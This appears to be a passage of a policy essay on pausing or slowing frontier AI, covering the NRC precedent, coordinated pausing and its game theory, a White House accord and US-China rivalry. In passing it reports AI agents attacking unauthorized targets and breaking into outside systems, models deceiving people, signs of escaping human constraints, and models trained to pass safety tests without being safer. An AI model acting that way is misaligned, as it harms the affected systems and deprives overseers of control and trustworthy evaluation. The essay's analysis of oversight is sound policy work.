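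James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, accepted the Calvert Cliffs ruling despite protests from utilities. He told industry leaders that the AEC's job was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest". But the AEC was still promoting nuclear power, and critics kept attacking its double role. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an agency for energy research and development, which both started in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Safety was only part of the motive. Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted reactors licensed faster.

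The NRC did eventually stop granting operating licences to new plants, after about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in March 1979. It allowed fuel loading and low-power testing again in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August. Over the following nine years, it licensed more than 40 other reactors. The AEC might also have paused licensing after a meltdown. It resisted a halt in 1971, but the evidence then was an ambiguous experiment, which is a much weaker reason to stop.

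The AEC's history is better evidence against combining promotion with regulation than against public ownership, because private utilities owned the plants that the AEC licensed. A government could repeat the AEC's mistake without owning an AI company, by promising to win the AI race while deciding which models were safe. Congress fixed the problem by creating a separate public regulator, the NRC, and it could do the same for a nationalized AGI project. But Congress was less strict with the government's own nuclear work, and never gave the NRC general authority over the nuclear weapons plants.

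Reactors were also easier to pause than AI would be. A utility needed years to build one at a known site, and could not operate it without a licence. AI developers train models in data centres that are also used for many other things, and a model might become dangerous before anyone applies to release it. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of 1978, so the NRC was not holding back strong demand. The United States also did not have to fear that a rival would gain a decisive military lead during the pause.

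Even a legal separation can weaken over time. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's development work, now has a programme to help companies build test reactors quickly. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reports that the department has radically cut the rules for these reactors. A rule set out in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets the NRC rely more directly on the department's earlier approvals when it licenses commercial versions.

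### What OpenAI proposed in June 2026

OpenAI agrees that governments should decide the pace. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for federal legislation, says such decisions "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The company wants elected representatives to make these decisions, with advice from a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The post introducing the proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), also calls for a national framework based on state safety laws and a plan to make society more resilient to AI.

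Under the proposal, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before releasing them. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors would also periodically review models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Politicians would therefore know more about when a slowdown might be necessary, but they would need further legal powers to order one.

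Because of the deadline, developers could release their models without an evaluation if CAISI had too few staff. At the AEC, staff shortages had instead made utilities wait longer, because they could not build without a permit. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar criticism and warns that Congress might override state AI laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. It contrasts OpenAI's proposal with one that Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

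OpenAI's leaders have gone further on international rules. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 8, 2026), Altman and Pachocki supported an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In the same post, they said that building an automated AI researcher was one of OpenAI's three main goals, and that AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and offer the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). The offer of access could encourage compliance, but the forum would slow development only if its standards were strict enough to do so.

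### When the referee depends on the players

Companies can capture their regulator, gaining enough influence that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Karpf thinks this would happen to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects evaluators on much lower pay to apply for them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines.

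Karpf's criticism applies most strongly to voluntary monitoring. A public agency could pay its own inspectors and forbid them to join a company they had recently inspected. But companies can also influence the politicians who control the agency's powers and budget. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had made no donations to candidates or to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its president, Greg Brockman, had personally supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours the AI industry. OpenAI said it did not direct the group.

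Lobbying would continue under nationalization, since a state project would still buy chips and data centres from private suppliers. Nationalization would remove the AI companies' shareholders, who have the most to gain from weak rules, but the project's managers would have direct access to the officials meant to restrain them.

A government may hesitate to stop a company it relies on. Bostrom describes how American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. He suggests an AGI company might avoid a shutdown by raising the threat of Chinese competition. If AI companies became a major source of tax revenue, finance ministries would have another reason to keep them growing. But the US government also has power over its suppliers, as their largest customer and through the Defense Production Act. It could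 order a pause more easily if it had several suppliers and could keep using their existing models in the meantime.

Light regulation may never lead to a stop. Publishing a risk assessment does not oblige a company to act on it, and a company that finds a serious danger may fear losing its lead. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development, but said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was ahead. Quartz noted a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had weakened an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company attributed the change to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. If a law had required the halt, Anthropic could not have weakened it on its own.

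## The case that companies can slow down by agreement, and their attempt in 2026

Companies that want to slow down but fear being left behind could promise one another to do it together, without waiting for a new law or handing their laboratories to the state. But each company would still gain by breaking the promise while the others kept it, so the agreement would need some way to catch cheats and leave them worse off. Two researchers worked out a detailed plan in 2023. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow down together, but they promised much less than that.

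### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Unlike a general moratorium, the pause begins only when a model fails a test.

Suppose a company tests a partly trained model and finds that it could help an amateur design a biological weapon. The company stops training and fine-tuning that model. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and holds back research that would help others reach the same capability. It then notifies the other developers directly, by public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor, and they stop work on their own similar models.

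During the pause, the first company isolates the model, guards it against theft and tries to find out why it failed. It may train the model further to make it safer, or limit who can use it and how. Everyone resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might need to be stricter than the one that started the pause. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to keep their frontier models closed.

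How much work stops depends on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but don't settle on a definition. If all five companies train models of similar size in similar ways, a broad definition would stop frontier work at all five after one failed test. A narrow one might stop only the company that reported the problem, which would give companies a good reason not to report. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail.

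Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who notifies the others | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or a third party | The developer, by publishing results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
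| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They think developers should eventually have to pause by law. Until then, they consider the mutual auditor the most promising version, because it is more reliable than public pressure and more realistic than new legislation. Each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor, so the companies would not have to negotiate with one another. That may also reduce the antitrust risk, which depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves, according to Lawfare.

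A mutual auditor's decision could cost a company billions of dollars in revenue. Alaga and Schuett expect companies to accept that power only if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective enough and their main competitors sign up too. The post *Response to coordinated pausing* similarly argues that developers who worry about falling behind will want a clear account of what they get in return, and that the scheme's feasibility needs more work.

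Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might declare a false alarm to hold its rivals back, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Even without abuse, outside testers may examine a different version of a model from the one released, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Research during a pause may also undo some of the delay. If the pause stops large training runs but lets staff improve algorithms on small models, the companies can apply all those improvements at once when it ends. If better algorithms double each year what a given amount of compute can achieve, the same data centre could do about 41 percent more after a six-month pause. The next model would arrive later than planned, but the jump in ability would be larger.

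Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AGI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents risk nothing by agreeing in a survey, but a company that paused might lose customers to a rival that had also agreed.

### When an agreement enforces itself

A company will keep an agreement without outside enforcement if it expects to earn more by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose a company earns c a year while everyone keeps the agreement, d a year while it cheats in secret, and p a year after the others discover the cheating and resume racing for good. Secret cheating earns the most and renewed racing the least, so d > c > p. Let k be the number of years a company can cheat before the others notice.

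The company also cares less about money it will receive later. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, it values $100 next year as much as $90 now.

Restraint brings in c every year, which is worth c/(1−δ) in total. Cheating brings in d for k years and p every year after that, which is worth [d(1−δ^k) + pδ^k]/(1−δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

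δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

If c = 10, d = 30 and p = 6, the right-hand side is 20/24, or about 0.83. If the others would notice a breach after one year, the company keeps the agreement as long as δ is at least 0.83. If they would take four years, δ must be at least 0.96, so only a very patient company would keep it.

The formula also works for fractions of a year. A company with a δ of 0.9 would stay honest if it expected the others to catch it within about 21 months. But δ also depends on how likely the company thinks its business is to last. Suppose its δ would normally be 0.95, but it sees a 30 percent chance that within a year it will go bankrupt or someone else will build AGI and make its business worthless. Its δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and it would stay honest only if it expected to be caught within about five months.

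Fines can deter even an impatient company. A company with a δ of 0.7 would cheat in this example even if it expected to be caught after a year. A fine of just over 15 at that point, about a year and a half of its earnings under restraint, would make complying the better choice. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue, because courts often cannot force a company to carry out a contract and can only make it pay for the breach.

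All this assumes that the others can punish a cheat by going back to racing, which doesn't work if the cheat has already won. Suppose one year of secret work produces AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up, and the company earns 50 a year from then on. Cheating then brings 30 in the first year and 50 in every later one, while restraint brings 10 a year, so no value of δ makes restraint worthwhile. A patient company is more tempted to cheat than an impatient one, because it cares more about the years after its victory.

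A possible breakout can make the agreement unsustainable even if it would probably fail. Let q be the chance that the breakout wins for good, and suppose that otherwise the agreement collapses as before. The company that cheats can then expect to earn 50q + 6(1−q) in each later year, which is more than 10 if q is above about 9 percent. Above that level, the agreement fails however patient the companies are. If q is 5 percent, an agreement is still possible, but δ has to be at least 0.92 when cheating is discovered after a year.

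These payoffs are invented, and the value of winning is especially uncertain. A company might value winning at less than 10 if it thought a hurried breakout would probably end in a disaster that ruined it too, and it would then have a reason to hold back. But if companies mainly see AGI as a prize, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, because early on a few months of cheating would gain only a temporary lead.

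### The 2023 letter and the employees' statement

Early on, however, there may be less to gain from waiting. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause at a time when a breakout would probably not have decided anything, and no leading developer joined in. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it released in December. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and one imposed by governments if the companies did not act quickly. But the letter committed no company to anything, and unlike Alaga and Schuett's scheme, it did not make the pause depend on test results.

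Amodei still thinks a pause made "little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes an extra year or two would be much more useful now, since current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. If he is right, a slowdown has become more useful, but the reward for cheating on an agreement has also grown.

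In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt. It still committed to delay, but mainly if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, so rivals could no longer count on it to stop. Its June call for a way to slow or pause frontier development did not commit it to do either.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the researchers' July appeal, asked for US support for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. It drew 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies. The signatories did not ask their employers to slow down, and their employers promised nothing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the American AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

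Even so, the list of names was useful to the companies. It included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. A company that had assumed its rivals would never consider slowing down could now see that some of their most senior researchers wanted the option.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On September 9, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that the company was acting irresponsibly. Amodei published his three-step plan three days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause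 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Alaga and Schuett's third step rests on the same idea, that one company's failure is a warning about every company's models. But their scheme would require the other companies to stop work on similar models, while Amodei asked only that they take enough time to make their models safe.

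The only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic adopted immediately and without conditions was to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator.

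Embedded evaluators could shorten k, the time before rivals learn that a company is cheating, but they would not slow anything down by themselves. With the payoffs used above, a company with a δ of 0.9 would cheat if it expected to hide a training run for three years, but not if evaluators were likely to find it within six months. The evaluators would also have to be free to report cheating to the other companies, or at least to a regulator. If several companies let in the same evaluators, the arrangement would be close to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but it would still lack their central commitment to stop when the auditor reports a failure.

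Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman also said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though he did not say by how much.

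Musk wrote "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Earlier in the summer he had suggested that competitors should have a week or two to examine one another's new models before release, since they understand the technology better than officials do. Those competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate any faults they found. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and he made no new commitment either. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far any of the companies would go.

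### Those who refused

Mark Zuckerberg did not want Meta to take part in a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm.

Zuckerberg is right that any company can slow its own work without anyone's permission. The argument from liability is weaker. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the damage Amodei describes could bankrupt most companies. It also works only if courts can tell whose model caused the damage. It doesn't help a company that wants to be careful but expects a less careful rival to overtake it.

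Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. He said each company should take its time until it is confident that the market will appreciate its product. Customers can punish a company for selling unreliable software, but they have much less influence over what happens during training, which they never see. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, although that does not make Huang wrong.

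Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with much of Amodei's plan, including the embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing". But he objected to leaving control to "a handful of entities" and wanted other countries, academics and the rest of the industry to have a say. A broader group might have more legitimacy, but it would take longer to agree.

Meta's refusal matters more for a slowdown than Microsoft's reservations. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI slowed down while Meta did not, Meta could catch up, and each of the four would have to judge how long it could wait without losing its lead. They might still slow down a little, particularly if Meta was some way behind. But the closer Meta got, the more each of them would gain by leaving the agreement.

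### The White House accord

President Trump opposed the calls for a slowdown. On September 29, six companies signed an accord with him that brought Zuckerberg and Huang into the same agreement as Amodei and Altman by leaving out the subject on which they disagreed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

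The commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #83* (2026), so a company that breaks them risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger may be a serious threat to companies that rely on the government for contracts and permits, but it is unpredictable, and Trump has shown no sign that he would use it to slow anyone down.

The accord's outside audits are some progress on testing, but the companies did not promise to tell one another about failures or to stop when a rival's model proved dangerous. A White House task force might fill part of this gap. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in October by telling the companies to report incidents. If it warned the other developers whenever it received a serious report, it would carry out one step of coordinated pausing, though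 the companies could respond however they liked.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by then. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

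### Whether anything slowed down

By November, Anthropic had let in embedded evaluators, adopted its 14-day wait and delayed its next model by six weeks. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". However, delaying a share sale does not delay research, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time. On the day of the accord, it also announced a range of new products, including a more independent personal assistant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new frontier models in November.

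Nobody appears to have measured any slowing of the frontier as a whole, and doing so would be difficult. Altman promised that progress would be slower than it could have been, so checking this would require estimating how fast OpenAI would have gone otherwise. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research since the spring, and new safety measures had reduced that pace by a fifth, research would still be moving 60 percent faster than in the spring, and someone who looked only at model releases would see no restraint.

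Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case, because the company said what it had postponed and for how long. But the frontier is the best models from any company, so if a competitor releases an equally good model in those six weeks, the frontier has not slowed. The delay would have had a larger effect if the other companies had matched it, but none of them had promised to.

Over the summer and autumn, monitoring improved at Anthropic, OpenAI promised the same, and there was a modest delay at one company. The companies had not agreed on a speed, a trigger for stopping or a penalty for carrying on. But they had been seriously discussing a slowdown for only about three months, and monitoring has to come before any agreement that depends on catching cheats.

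### Investors and staff

Alaga and Schuett think companies can overcome their investors' objections to a pause. If all the leading developers stop together, investors who want a stake in a frontier company have no faster one to switch to. Investors may also want to look responsible. This argument is much weaker if a large company such as Meta stays out, and investors can still move their money out of AI.

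A pause is also expensive for a company that has promised to pay for data centres whether it uses them or not. Suppose it spends $4 billion a month on compute and uses half for training. A three-month halt to training would leave it paying $6 billion for idle chips, unless it had other work ready for them, such as safety research or serving more customers. Alaga and Schuett therefore recommend planning for pauses in advance and not promising customers a release date.

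Planned share sales add to the pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning protects Anthropic from later claims by investors that it hid the danger, but it does not oblige the company to give up any growth to reduce that danger. Shareholders who paid a price based on rapid growth will expect that growth.

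A more general problem may also lead companies to spend too little on preparing to slow down together. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that everyone benefits from such preparation, but only a few bear its costs. If a company spends $100 million on a system that would let all five leading developers pause safely, and each of the five benefits by $40 million, the total benefit is $200 million, but the company that pays loses $60 million. The companies could share the cost, or a government could pay, as the employees' statement suggested.

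Employees have mixed incentives too. Many own stock, and someone with $3 million of it would lose $1 million if a long pause cut the share price by a third. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models might also leave for a company that had not paused. But staff are hard to replace, so they can press companies to be more cautious. Amodei says in his November essay that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious reason to say this, but companies competing for a few thousand researchers would plausibly notice what those researchers care about.

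Staff can warn their managers about danger, but managers do not have to listen. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under an agreement, employees could instead report breaches to an auditor or regulator, and Alaga and Schuett recommend a whistleblower programme. But the people who know most about a secret training run may own shares that would fall in value if it were exposed. The US securities regulator deals with a similar problem by giving whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. An agreement between AI companies could do the same, but only if it included penalties large enough to fund the rewards.

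## The case that rivalry between states decides the matter, whoever owns the laboratories

Every company that signed the White House accord is American. Even if they all agreed to slow down, or the US government nationalized them all, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI could carry on. Many people conclude that who owns the American laboratories matters much less than what China does. Some of them think the United States should therefore not slow down at all, while others think only a worldwide halt would work.

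### Trump, Sacks and Cowen

President Trump told reporters in Ireland on September 13 that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that people asking for restraint were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, that only China was happy about it, and that he had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

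If Trump has that power, he could probably slow the companies down. He objects that the danger is imaginary and the prize is enormous, which are reasons not to want a slowdown. But what a president wants limits what everyone else can do, and it would limit a state project most of all. Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks even though Trump opposed a slowdown, but the head of a national project who tried the same thing might be fired.

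David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also treats a slowdown as possible. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or replacing product liability with an approval process. His advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose introduction he signed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. If the companies took Sacks's advice and Chinese developers carried on, the United States might lose that race.

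The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that AI could prolong American hegemony, and that waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI do what people intend. He also saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation, since governments could not even make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. But rival states do sometimes limit their most dangerous weapons while agreeing on little else. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missile defences in May 1972, while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

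More recently, Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026) answers in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, because they expect AI to become extremely powerful. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so high share prices are poor evidence that it is safe.

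The argument from China is also much stronger against the United States pausing alone than against safety rules or a pause that includes China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, and points out that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too.

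### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's position lies between the two camps. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But he wants democracies to coordinate with one another without waiting for an agreement with authoritarian governments. Without that agreement, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, unless they are willing to fall behind.

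Suppose American developers are L months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up after L months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up after 2L months, but by then the Americans have made only L months of progress, so they have again delayed AI by L months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay is the same.

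Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If every American developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up about half of that lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, four to eight times as long as the lead.

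Raschka worked from public benchmark scores, which leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. A model can also do well on a popular test without being as useful in practice. The gap varies by subject, too. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a field that particularly worries governments.

Anthropic hopes to lengthen the US lead over China. It argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. It expects a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington closes loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracks down on distillation (training one model on another's answers). If the loopholes stay open, it expects near-parity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The longer lead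 would allow the year or two that Amodei wants, but only if the United States were willing to give up all of it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates it. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could then cut its research speed by about 47 percent (1 − 1/1.9) and still keep pace with the Chinese laboratory. Such a slowdown would not use up the lead, so it could continue for as long as the compute advantage lasted.

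Parrack adds that going slower may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Even if China's models became as good as American ones, the United States could still run many more copies. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for using AI, 17 times as much as China's half unit.

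But if American research is really 1.9 times as fast, the lead should be growing quickly. Measured by public scores, it is only a few months. Copying may partly explain this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

This creates a possible exception to Amodei's limit. *America First*, an essay that describes its own argument as speculation, suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, American companies might be able to slow the whole frontier by themselves and still keep their lead. If f is the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work, and L is the American lead in months, the American companies could pause for L/(1 − f) months before Chinese developers caught up. With a three-month lead, that is six months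 if f is one half, and a year only if f is three quarters. These figures are probably too high, because Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models for a while after new ones stopped appearing. The essay recommends measuring f, which nobody seems to have done.

Ownership affects the size of the advantage too. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States did not. If five American companies split nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units against one for a pooled Chinese project, which is still an advantage but much smaller than nine to one. A single American project would have all nine, although the government could also get some of the benefit of pooling by requiring companies to share compute.

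Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't obvious how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If a few months' lead is not decisive, the United States could accept losing it, and Amodei's limit would be less strict than it looks.

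In December, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. In November he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. The later statement suggests that he mostly objects to pausing without China.

### The case for a worldwide halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no likely lead is long enough to solve the alignment problem, which they think might take decades. They estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up within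 a couple of years.

They argue that researchers are not on track to align superintelligence, that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that if only the cautious stop, the others will carry on. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, and propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training compute and ban some research. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that refused to join. The limits would apply to companies and governments alike, so who owned a laboratory would make little difference.

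The plan needs only two governments to agree at the start, if they are powerful enough to bring in the rest. The nuclear powers tried something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has kept the number of nuclear states much lower than many people expected in the 1960s, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has lived with that failure, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive a similar one. The coalition would therefore have to enforce a halt more strictly than anyone has enforced the nuclear treaty.

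Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would hurt financial markets. They add that the political will for it does not yet exist. They still want governments to prepare, because a halt will be harder to monitor as chips spread and developers find better methods. Some governments might also want a halt for other reasons, such as fear that AI could cause mass unemployment or destabilize the nuclear balance.

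Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favor cooperation, but for a different reason. They argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if that country is likely to win. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that someone can build AGI soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Under those assumptions, two countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as rival companies. In the paper's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

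They reply that the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others, and that racing makes several disasters more likely, such as developers losing control of their systems or a frightened rival starting a war to prevent its own defeat. To add such a danger to the illustration, suppose that both countries lose 1.5 whenever either races, because an AI that escaped control would endanger both. Racing alone now brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other country races, holding back brings −1.5 and joining in brings 0.5. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 4.5p − 1.5 and racing is worth 2p + 0.5, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 80 percent.

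The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a country might keep racing even after it accepted that racing was dangerous. To stop, it would need to be fairly sure that its rival would stop too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries can influence their rivals through deterrence and cooperation, and in 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun. Trump's remarks make it harder to believe that the United States is not racing, so whether there is a race depends largely on China.

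### What is known about Chinese attitudes

The early signs were discouraging. Chinese state media called the September proposals an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). The heads of American companies had asked for slower progress, but Chinese developers do not seem to have done the same. Their silence is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States, because Chinese executives and researchers have good reason not to campaign publicly on national strategy.

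President Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a channel for handling AI incidents but no major breakthroughs, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which commits neither country to anything. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had seen signs of an opening for talks on loss of control and urged both governments to start discussing the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

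The most encouraging evidence came in November from an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In September, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) had said that China needed to be "properly scared", and the Qiushi essay suggests that some people close to the leadership are. But fear can also lead Beijing to race if it expects the Americans to continue whatever it does.

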